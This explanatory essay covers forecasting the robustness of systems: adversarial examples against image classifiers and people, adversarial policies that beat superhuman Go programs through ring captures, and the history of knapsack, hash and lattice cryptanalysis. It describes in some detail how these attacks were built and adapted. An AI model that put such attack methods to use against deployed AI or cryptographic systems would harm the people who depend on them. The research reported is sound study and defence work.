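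Recognising photographs is probably not a task of this kind. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, proved a converse: if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, cryptographers can use the task to build ciphers. They would find it "very surprising" if recognising natural images could be used this way, so they suspect that the right learning algorithm exists but nobody has found it. Their converse covers only a strong kind of hardness, in which one attacker defeats every efficient learner, so training a robust network could still take an impractical amount of computation without yielding any cryptography.

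### People as robust classifiers

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, like Pal and colleagues, cite human vision as evidence that a robust classifier for photographs exists. If people recognise nearly every photograph despite any small change, then human vision is such a classifier, and it is fast enough to be practical.

But small changes to a picture can also alter what people see in it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to design changes to pictures of animals, then showed each picture to people for a fifth of a second. With the largest changes, about 90% of answers no longer named the original kind of animal. When the changes targeted one of nine kinds, people chose that kind 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Letting people look for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.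 Changes designed with ordinary networks had hardly any effect.

These changes had a length of 30 across 150,528 numbers. That works out to about 20 levels out of 255 for each number, more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit. People also needed changes about twice as large as a similar robust network did.

Much smaller changes have a measurable but slight effect on people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two altered copies of one picture, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. When no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people gave the answer the attack intended 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network that had not been used to design the changes gave that answer 85.3% of the time. When people had to name a single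 altered picture, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16 levels. Other experiments disagree about how similar people and networks are. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that images altered to fool networks also affect people who see them briefly, while *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found weak agreement between people and networks that depended heavily on the design of the experiment.

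All these experiments probably understate how easily an attacker could fool people. Researchers can't calculate the gradient of a brain the way attackers can for a network, so they have to test people with changes designed for other systems.

Another problem is that people decide the correct label for a photograph. If an altered picture of a dog makes most people see a cat, it is arguably now a picture of a cat, so people can hardly fail the test.

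Even if people are robust to adversarial examples, most forecasts are about a class of models that does not include the brain. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that people learn from a moving, three-dimensional world and use sight for many purposes, and that the visual cortex has many feedback connections, which typical image networks lack. Human vision may therefore refute the claim that no classifier can be robust, but it does not show whether a network trained on labelled photographs can be.

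### Checking the conditions

For a forecaster in 2019, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem was more useful as a suggestion of what to measure than as evidence, together with the long list of broken defences, that robust image classifiers were impossible. It pointed to a possible cause, which Mahloujifar and colleagues then measured on two image sets. Their results suggested that little improvement was left on MNIST and a good deal on CIFAR-10, which no one could have learned from the list of broken defences. The best network's error rate under attack on CIFAR-10 has since fallen to about 25%. That is below the 29% in the table, but the 29% applies to classifiers that get about 14% of unaltered images wrong. For classifiers that get about 6% wrong, the estimate was 18%.

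## Go programs and a test of whether architecture was the cause

Researchers directly tested a suspected cause of a weakness in programs that play the board game Go by replacing one feature of the programs' design and checking whether the weakness went away.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

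### How a superhuman program plays

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when this research began, follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo then searches ahead. In each search step, it follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't yet evaluated, evaluates that position with the network, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. It may take thousands of these steps before each move.

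The network learns from games the program plays against itself (self-play). Training adjusts it to predict the winner of each game and the moves that the search chose. The search usually improves on the network's first guess, so learning to imitate the search improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate that KataGo's network without search is about as strong as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

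### Groups that form a ring

Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it couldn't see the network's weights. Its training took 14% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. The program loses to amateurs, so it didn't beat KataGo by playing Go well.

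The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's own. It then surrounds the ring from outside, fills the ring's liberties and captures it. An amateur in KataGo's place would capture the stones inside the ring first. In a game described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker began the encirclement on move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189. For most of such a game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

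More search helps KataGo, but slowly. The attacker still won 82% of games when KataGo took a million search steps per move, and 72% when it took ten million, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

### Why convolution was the natural suspect

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs and would normally win no games against programs this strong. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

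*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) lists six vulnerable programs: KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. All six apparently use convolutional networks, though the code of Golaxy and FineArt is secret.

Convolution was also a plausible cause, because a convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a large group has to pass through many layers. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the networks had learned a local method of judging groups that fails on rings. Any two stones in a ring are connected by two routes along the stones, rather than the single route in a group that branches like a tree, so a method that passes information from stone to stone might, for example, count the same liberties twice. A transformer isn't restricted to neighbouring points, because attention lets every point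 draw on every other point within a single layer.

### Replacing the network

Tseng and colleagues followed a training recipe similar to KataGo's but replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a transformer adapted to grids such as images. They trained it only on games it played against itself, so it couldn't have acquired the weakness by imitating a convolutional program. They rate it as equal to the strongest professionals at 32,768 steps per move, and it won two of three games against professionals, according to the project's page *Vision transformer*.

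After further training against the transformer, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 78% of games, even though the transformer was taking 65,536 search steps per move. The attacker's strategy was again to capture a ring of stones. Pelrine, playing without a computer's help, also beat the transformer this way.

Before this extra training, the attacker had won only 2.5% of games against the transformer, at 512 steps. If Tseng and colleagues had stopped there, the transformer would have looked nearly immune, and convolution would have looked like the cause of the vulnerability. As with defences for image classifiers, the result depended on adapting the attack to the system being tested.

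The transformer shared another weakness with older programs. It lost its one game to a professional after a complicated corner pattern in the opening that earlier programs had also handled badly. KataGo had overcome this problem by training on hand-constructed positions, which the transformer's training did not include. Here the training data seems to have mattered more than the type of network.

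### Why one transformer was worth more than another convolutional program

The six vulnerable programs were so similar that they amounted to only a few independent trials. Testing a seventh program of the same kind would not have helped identify the cause.

Suppose someone thought convolution and some other shared property were equally likely to be the cause, and that a transformer had a 10% chance of showing the weakness if convolution was the cause and a 90% chance if it wasn't. Once the transformer shows the weakness, the probability that convolution is the cause falls from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 10%. Testing a seventh convolutional program trained by self-play would have left the probability at 50% whatever the result, because that program would have been equally likely to show the weakness on either hypothesis.

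A better way to find the cause of a universal failure is therefore to list the features that the failing systems share and build a system that lacks just one of them. This can also take fairly little computing power. The transformer took 563 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics chip) to train, compared with about 21,700 for the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked.

The transformer had less training than KataGo as well as a different architecture, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The transformer needed tens of thousands of search steps to match top professionals, while a KataGo network from December 2023 is superhuman with 64. A transformer trained for longer might lose the weakness. Tseng and colleagues say they cannot rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would solve the problem.

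Beating the transformer also took considerable compute. The attacker had already trained for 2,223 GPU-days, and its extra training took about 409 more, nearly three-quarters as much as the transformer's own training. The 78% figure is good evidence that the weakness exists in a transformer, but not that someone training an attacker from scratch could exploit it with little compute.

The experiment shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional programs, though convolution could still make it worse. Because the experiment covers only one game, one replacement architecture and one training method, it provides little evidence about which weaknesses of other AI systems would survive a change of design.

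### Is self-play the cause?

Of the remaining explanations, Tseng and colleagues mainly suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself may rarely explore the moves that lead to rings. It can then settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings. They also mention that the weakness might come from deep learning more broadly.

A later attempt to remove the weakness gives a reason to doubt that self-play is needed to produce it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on the same million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and in the other, transformer layers replaced three of the ten blocks. Using 24 games from Wang and colleagues' attacker, Ju, Wu and colleagues put the probability of a successful attack at 70.44% for the convolutional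 network and 23.91% for the mixed one.

The convolutional network was vulnerable even though it had never trained by self-play. Large rings are normally very rare in Go, so a shortage of examples could explain the weakness in both kinds of training. The comparison also suggests that architecture affects how well a known attack works. But the attack was not retrained against the mixed network, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer had looked much safer than that network before they retrained their attacker.

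Search is the easiest of the shared properties to vary, because a user can switch it off. When KataGo played without search, Wang and colleagues' attacker won all 1,000 games against it.

| Property that the six programs share | Change | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Search | KataGo with no search | 100% of games |
| Convolutional network | Tseng and colleagues' transformer | 78% of games |
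| Self-play | Ju and colleagues' convolutional network, trained on human games | 70%, estimated on 24 games |

None of the three properties seems to be necessary on its own, though the evidence on self-play is the weakest because it comes from a fixed set of games. A closer test would keep KataGo's network and change how it trains. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might expose the network to rings and teach it to handle them.

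### Training on rings

If Go programs misjudge rings because they see too few in training, more examples should help. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This mild form of adversarial training stopped the original attacker, but new attackers found rings that KataGo still misjudged.

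Tseng and colleagues then tried a more intensive defence, with nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each defence round, 18% of the games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the current attacker at 256 steps, but the next attacker usually found another variant. The table shows how the defended programs did against attackers trained to beat them, and each attacker's total training computation as a share of the defended program's.

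| Defended program | Search steps per move | Attacker's computation | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds, final attacker | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
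| After nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | under 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds, separate attacker | 4,096 | under 5% | 4% |

The separate attacker had no access to the versions from earlier rounds, so it better represents an outsider playing the finished program. It won easily at 512 steps but hardly ever at 4,096. More search made every attack in the table harder, but 16 times as much search reduced the program's losses to the final attacker only from 59% to 42%.

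All the attackers in the table won by capturing rings, which differed in size, position and especially the shape of the stones inside them. People find these differences minor and can defend against every variant about equally well. The programs apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what the kinds have in common, so a simple shortage of examples can't be the full explanation. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 512 steps without any ring, by exploiting KataGo's odd tendency to give away two stones.

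Intensive training on rings also weakened KataGo's play. The network that Tseng and colleagues started from won 66% of games against the version that had been through all nine rounds, when both used 4,096 steps.

This kind of training might still work, since nine rounds are too few to rule it out. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but the attackers took 18 times as much as the defence, which limited the number of rounds. Tseng and colleagues think a faster way to find new attacks might let developers train against enough of them to remove the weakness.

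### Transformers in KataGo

People still report beating the best programs in this way. In August 2026, Ke Jie, a world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can win by playing in a deliberately foolish, messy style, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *Eight-time Go champion Ke Jie shares a sure way to beat AI* (2026). Without a test, his remark doesn't establish how the newest networks would do.

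Those networks have since changed architecture too. In July 2026 KataGo made its first official release that supports transformers, which it described as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. It then began using them for self-play, and its strongest rated network is now a transformer. The announcements concern strength and speed, and a stronger network can still misjudge rings. Training a fresh attacker against one of the new networks would be a better test, because it would show whether the weakness persists in a transformer much stronger than the one Tseng and colleagues could train.

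## Knapsack ciphers and hash functions judged by their broken relatives

The Go researchers could build a program without the suspected feature and see whether it still lost, but cryptographers often have to decide whether to trust a design when attackers have broken only its relatives. Knapsack ciphers and the hash functions descended from MD4 both had long records of failure. People were right to distrust the next knapsack cipher, but those who expected the next hash function to fail have so far been wrong.

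### A cipher that hides an easy puzzle

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only that key's owner has the private key that decrypts it. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first such ciphers in 1978. It uses the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a given list, called weights, add up to a given total. With n weights there are 2ⁿ possible selections, and no known method is fast for every list.

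Some lists are easy because each weight is larger than the sum of the earlier ones, as in 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, 57, 120, 251. A total of 251 or more must include 251, because the other seven weights add up to only 233. The same reasoning, applied to what is left of the total, then shows whether 120 is included, and so on down the list.

The owner keeps this easy list private and publishes a disguised version. To disguise the list, the owner picks a modulus larger than the sum of the weights, here 491, and a multiplier, here 41. The owner then multiplies each weight by 41, divides the result by 491 and keeps the remainder.

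| Private weight | 2 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 30 | 57 | 120 | 251 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public weight | 82 | 123 | 287 | 83 | 248 | 373 | 10 | 471 |
| The letter K | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Computers store the letter K as the byte 01001011. To encrypt it, the sender adds the public weights that line up with the 1s: 123 + 248 + 10 + 471 = 852. The owner reverses the disguise by multiplying by 12, which works because 12 × 41 = 492, one more than the modulus, 491. Multiplying 852 by 12 gives 10,224, which leaves a remainder of 404 when divided by 491. On the private list, 404 is 3 + 30 + 120 + 251. These are the second, fifth, seventh and eighth weights, so the byte is 01001011.

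A real key would have had about 100 weights of about 200 bits each. Odlyzko writes in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* that at that size the cipher could run more than 100 times faster than RSA, its main rival.

### How Shamir broke it

The disguise leaves traces. Take a public weight a and the private weight b it came from. Multiplying a by 12 gives b plus some whole number k of 491s, so 12a = 491k + b. Dividing by 491a gives

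12/491 = k/a + b/(491a)

When b is small, the last term is tiny, and k/a nearly equals the secret fraction 12/491. The first three weights give 2/82, 3/123 and 7/287, which all equal 1/41, or 0.02439, compared with 0.02444 for the secret fraction.

An attacker can use 1/41 instead of the secret fraction by dividing each public weight by 41 and keeping the remainder. The remainders are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 10 and 20. The last five form another easy list, and their sum is below 41. Dividing the encrypted message, 852, by 41 leaves 32, which is 20 + 10 + 2, so the eighth, seventh and fifth bits are 1 and the sixth and fourth are 0. Subtracting 471, 10 and 248 from 852 leaves 123, the second public weight, so the second bit is 1 and the first and third are 0. These bits give the attacker the K without 12 or 491.

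Nobody could spot a common factor like this in a full-sized key, but in the spring of 1982 Adi Shamir announced a method that works anyway. It compares five public weights that came from small private ones. For any two of them, a₁ and a₂, the products k₁a₂ and k₂a₁ have about 4n binary digits but differ by a number with only about n digits. Agreement this close is so rare that usually only one set of k values produces it, and Shamir realised that a recent theorem by Hendrik Lenstra gave an efficient way to find that set. The attacker doesn't know which five weights to use but can try every group of five. After that, the attacker can read messages about as fast as the owner.

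Other knapsack ciphers were soon broken too. One obvious repair was to disguise the list several times, with a new multiplier and modulus each time. Ernest Brickell broke that version in 1984. Odlyzko writes that experts had been suspicious from the start, because it was easy to invent knapsack ciphers that looked attractive but were insecure. Another reason for suspicion was that every encrypted message reveals a little information. For example, since 852 is even, the message must use an even number of the odd public weights.

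### Density and short vectors

Another kind of attack ignores the disguise altogether. It depends on the density of the public list:

density = n / log₂(largest weight)

The example has a density of 8/8.88, or 0.90. A real key, with 100 weights of 200 bits each, has a density of about 0.5.

The attack turns the puzzle into a geometry problem about a lattice, a regular grid of points reached by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few starting vectors. For each public weight, the attacker writes down a vector with a 1 in that weight's position, the weight in an extra last position, and zeros elsewhere. One more vector has minus the encrypted total in the last position and zeros elsewhere. Adding this vector to those for 123, 248, 10 and 471 gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0), which is the message followed by a zero and is much shorter than most vectors in the lattice.

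Lattice reduction is the search for short vectors like this one. The best-known method, LLL, repeatedly subtracts multiples of some vectors from others until they are all fairly short. It can find the wrong vector if the lattice has other short ones. In the example, subtracting the vector for 82 from the vector for 83 gives a vector of length 1.7, which is shorter than the message's length of 2.

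Larger weights make such accidents rare. In 2005 Nguyen and Stern gave a simple way to count them in *Adapting Density Attacks to Low-Weight Knapsacks*. A typical message has n/2 ones, and at most about 2^(1.547n) lists of n whole numbers are no longer than the message in the geometric sense. If the owner picks the weights at random up to some size A, each of these rival lists fits the encrypted total by chance with probability at most about 1/A. A fitting rival is therefore unlikely when A is well above 2^(1.547n), which means a density below 1/1.547, or 0.646. With 100 weights and a density of 0.5, the chance that any rival fits is less than one in 40 trillion.

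Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko found this limit in the 1980s. Coster, Joux and colleagues later raised it to 0.94 by subtracting a half from every position. Each 0 or 1 in the message then becomes −½ or +½, which makes the vector shorter, so fewer other vectors in the lattice are as short. Both limits assume that the attacker can find the shortest vector, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that in every lattice. LLL is only guaranteed to find a vector within a certain factor of the shortest, and that factor grows exponentially with the dimension, but in practice LLL does much better.

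Designers had few ways to avoid this attack. Galbraith (2012) explains in *Cryptosystems Based on Lattices* that repeating the disguise makes the weights larger, which lowers the density and helps the attack. A density much above 1 doesn't work either, because different messages then have the same total. Some designers raised the density by allowing only messages with few 1s, but Nguyen and Stern showed that this doesn't rule out lattice attacks.

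### What the broken knapsacks established

When Odlyzko wrote his survey, around 1990, a few knapsack ciphers had resisted every attack. He considered the Chor-Rivest cipher one of the most attractive of these, but Serge Vaudenay broke it in 1998. In 2005 Nguyen and Stern wrote that attackers had broken every proposal except a 2000 design by Okamoto, Tanaka and Uchiyama, which they believed might be secure with well-chosen settings.

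This record contains fewer independent trials than it seems to, because many of the ciphers disguised an easy list by the same modular multiplication. But cryptographers knew why those ciphers failed. The multiplication leaves traces, and the low-density attack works regardless of the disguise. These reasons justified distrusting the next cipher of this kind before anyone broke it. They did not show that every possible knapsack cipher is weak, and Galbraith notes that the knapsack problem itself remains hard at high density.

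A forecaster who extended the failure of knapsack ciphers to all lattice-based encryption would have made a serious mistake. Odlyzko advised anyone judging a knapsack cipher to assume that attackers can find the shortest vectors in lattices efficiently. That was sensible caution for ciphers with about 100 weights. Applied to lattices in general, the same assumption would have ruled out the encryption that now protects much of the web, which is secure only if short vectors are hard to find.

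It is based on a problem called learning with errors, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, the same year as Nguyen and Stern's verdict. The attacker sees many linear equations in some secret numbers, each with a small error added, and has to find those numbers. School algebra would be enough if there were no errors, but the main known attacks have to search for short vectors in lattices of many hundreds of dimensions. Regev also proved that anyone who could solve random cases of the problem could use a quantum computer to solve even the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. Merkle and Hellman had no such theorem. Their public lists were easy ones in disguise rather than random ones, so the difficulty of the general knapsack problem didn't protect them.

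Lattice designs have failed too. Galbraith describes an early signature scheme in which each signature reveals a point inside a shape whose sides are the private key, so an attacker who collects enough signatures can work out the key. Attackers also targeted every early candidate for program obfuscation, several of which used lattice mathematics. The class of designs that use lattices is therefore too broad to condemn or trust as a whole.

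### Hash functions that share a design

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, its digest. People usually sign a document's digest rather than the document itself. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same digest, and someone who finds one can get a harmless document signed and move the signature to a harmful one. Collisions must exist, because there are more messages than digests, but a good hash function makes them impractical to find. Finding one by trial and error takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for a digest of n bits.

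MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-2 all follow the plan of MD4, which Ronald Rivest designed in 1990. They cut the message into blocks and keep an internal state. For each block, a compression function mixes the block into the state in dozens of small steps, using additions, rotations and bitwise logical operations. The digest comes from the state after the last block. Merkle, co-inventor of the knapsack cipher, and Ivan Damgård proved in 1989 that any collision in a hash function of this design contains a collision in its compression function, so the whole hash is safe from collisions if the compression function is.

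| Hash function | Year | Digest | First collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD4 | 1990 | 128 bits | 1995 |
| MD5 | 1992 | 128 bits | August 2004 |
| SHA-0 | 1993 | 160 bits | August 2004 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 160 bits | February 2017 |
| SHA-256, a version of SHA-2 | 2001 | 256 bits | none known |

Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues found the MD5 collision. In February 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced that they could find a SHA-1 collision with about 2⁶⁹ computations instead of 2⁸⁰. Nobody produced one until 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI did it with about 2⁶³ computations.

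By 2007, cryptanalysts had found collisions for three of SHA-2's relatives and had a credible method for finding them in the fourth. With four failures and no successes, Laplace's rule gives SHA-2 a one-in-six chance of surviving. It has survived for about 25 years. In 2024 cryptanalysts produced a collision for a version of SHA-256 cut down to 31 of its 64 steps, but no published attack finds collisions in the full function faster than trial and error.

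The attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 depended on how those functions feed a message into their steps, which SHA-2's designers changed. An attacker starts with two messages that differ in a few bits, follows the differences through the steps, and chooses the rest of the message so that the differences cancel out. MD5 feeds each piece of a message block into the steps four times, unaltered. SHA-1 stretches the block using only exclusive-or and rotation, so an attacker can calculate exactly where a changed bit will turn up again. SHA-2 also shifts and adds the pieces, which spreads a changed bit much further and makes its path depend on the carries in the addition. This explains why the attacks didn't carry over to SHA-2, but it doesn't prove that a better attack is impossible.

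The shared design has one intrinsic weakness. If a function's digest is its whole final state, anyone who knows a message's digest and length can continue from that state to compute the digest of a longer message, without seeing the original. MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 all allow this, and no improvement to the compression function can prevent it. The weakness to collisions, which worried people far more, depended on the particular compression function.

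### NIST prepares a replacement

NIST, the US standards institute, had to act before anyone knew how SHA-2 would fare. In 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010 and move to SHA-2, although SHA-2 was related to the broken functions. In November 2007 it opened a public competition for a new hash function, SHA-3, citing the collisions in MD4, MD5 and SHA-0 and the attack on SHA-1. NIST said it had no specific reason to expect a practical attack on SHA-2 soon, but that a successful one could be catastrophic for digital signatures. It also asked for designs different enough that an attack on SHA-2 would be unlikely to work on them.

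Designers submitted 64 entries, and in 2012 NIST chose Keccak, which keeps a 1,600-bit state, part of which it never outputs. By then NIST considered SHA-2 secure for general use, so it kept both functions. SHA-3 became a standard in 2015, two years before the first SHA-1 collision.

NIST could justify the competition without settling whether SHA-2 would fail. A backup is worth having if the chance of needing it, multiplied by the damage it would prevent, exceeds its cost. If it would prevent damage worth 1,000 times its cost, any chance of a break above 0.1% is enough. Declaring SHA-2 broken would have required much stronger evidence and forced everyone into a costly change that turned out to be unnecessary.

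SHA-2 is still in official use in 2026. The hash functions in CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's list of algorithms for national security systems, are mainly versions of SHA-2. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a deadline of 1 January for CNSA 2.0. AI has not yet done much damage to ciphers of a similar style. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview sped up an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, by a factor of 200 to 800. But the attack covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and remains impractical, according to *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (SC Media, 2026). *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) suggests that the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be more significant than the speedup.

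### Lattice encryption in 2026

The same model did more harm to HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST is considering. It found a previously unknown symmetry in the scheme and used it to recover a private key for the smallest version in under four hours. Aumasson reports that for the next size up, the attack cuts the estimated work of a break from 2¹²⁸ operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸. The attack depends on HAWK's particular lattice and doesn't extend to lattice cryptography in general.

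A broader result came on 30 November, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for structured lattices. These have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes encryption faster, and NIST's main encryption standard, ML-KEM, uses them. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, the computation the algorithm needs grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log₂ n) only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

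However, the attack's constants are enormous. Breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, many more than older attacks need. ML-KEM also reaches its higher security levels by adding components while keeping n at 256, so n never grows in the attacker's favour. CIRG expects improvements to the algorithm but doesn't know whether they will threaten the standards. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. The findings therefore raise doubts about the algebraic structure, not about lattices in general.

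Other recent results are just as far from practice. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any program must solve certain logic problems. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT work out what this could mean for structured lattices, and the resulting attack is theoretical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

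The experts' advice resembles what NIST did about SHA-2. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) tells current users of the lattice standards to change nothing for now, because a hurried mistake is a greater risk than the attack. CIRG wants NIST to standardise more varied alternatives, and recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems that can quickly swap one scheme for another. Much of the web already uses such combinations. In *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reports that about 70% of browser traffic to the network company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, typically together with an older algorithm.

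The older algorithms may now be the weaker half. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

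If Prince is right, judging ciphers by their relatives would have misled people about RSA as well. In 1990 RSA had a far better record than anything related to knapsacks, and experts now want to replace it with lattice encryption. Odlyzko wanted the search for secure knapsacks to continue partly because factoring, the problem behind RSA, might turn out to be easy, and people would then need a substitute.

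## Program obfuscation, where every early candidate was attacked

When attackers broke knapsack ciphers, people could switch to other ciphers that worked. They couldn't do the same with program obfuscation, because for decades nobody had a version they had good reason to trust. An obfuscator turns a program into one that gives the same outputs but hides how it works. A company could use one to let customers run a program containing a secret key without being able to extract the key. Cryptographers have considered the idea since at least 1976, according to *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022).

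### The strong goal

Suppose one person has the obfuscated code, and another can only send inputs to a server that runs the original program. Under the strong definition, an obfuscator is secure if the first person can't efficiently work out anything that the second can't.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. The core idea, as Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, explains, is that someone with the code can run the program on its own code. The proof uses a program that contains two random secret numbers, a and b, of say 128 bits each, and has two modes:

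- The first mode takes a number and returns b if the number is a, and 0 otherwise.
- The second mode takes another program, runs it on a for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

Someone with the code, however scrambled, can lock a copy of it in the first mode and give that copy to the second mode, which returns 1. If the first mode is changed so that it always returns 0, the same test returns 0, so anyone with the code can tell the two versions apart.

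Someone with access only to the server would have to guess a, or write a program that happens to return b when run on a. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2¹²⁸, so a trillion attempts have less than one chance in 10²⁶ of succeeding. Until an attempt succeeds, both versions return only zeros.

Some kinds of program accept only inputs too short to hold their own code. Barak and colleagues got round this difficulty by having the program supply an encrypted copy of the value a and help the user run the code on it, one logic gate at a time.

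Barak and colleagues designed a family of programs that no obfuscator can hide, which is enough to prove that no obfuscator works for every program. An obfuscator might still hide some useful programs, such as one that checks a password. The theorem that language models must hallucinate also relies on a contrived case.

### The weak goal

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. An obfuscator achieves iO if nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of any two programs that are the same size and give the same output for every input.

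Jain and colleagues give the example of the formula (x + y)¹⁶ − (x − y)¹⁶. Multiplying it out gives 32x¹⁵y + 1120x¹³y³ and six more terms. The two formulas always have the same value, so if they are padded to the same size, their obfuscated versions should look alike.

The impossibility proof doesn't apply to iO. An iO obfuscator only has to hide the difference between programs that give the same output on every input, and the two programs in the proof give different outputs on the input a. Combined with basic cryptographic tools, iO would still let cryptographers do many things they otherwise can't. For example, a group of any size could agree on a secret key after each member published a single message.

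### Multilinear maps

Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first mathematical candidate for iO in 2013. It used multilinear maps, which were also new. A multilinear map encodes numbers so that anyone can add them, multiply a limited number of them and test whether the result is zero. Ideally, nobody can learn anything else about them.

Most of these obfuscators first turn the program into a list of steps, with two matrices (grids of numbers) for each step. They scramble these with random matrices that cancel out, then encode the entries. To run the program, the user picks one matrix at each step according to a bit of the input, multiplies the chosen matrices, and tests whether the result is zero.

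The three families of multilinear maps, GGH13, CLT13 and GGH15 (named after their inventors' initials and the year), all had a weakness in the zero test. In CLT13, encodings are whole numbers modulo the product of many large secret primes, and taking remainders normally hides how a result was computed. But when the encoded result is zero, the zero test produces a number too small to wrap around the modulus, which gives the attacker an ordinary equation in the secret quantities. With enough of these equations, the attacker can find the secrets by linear algebra, in what cryptographers call a zeroizing attack.

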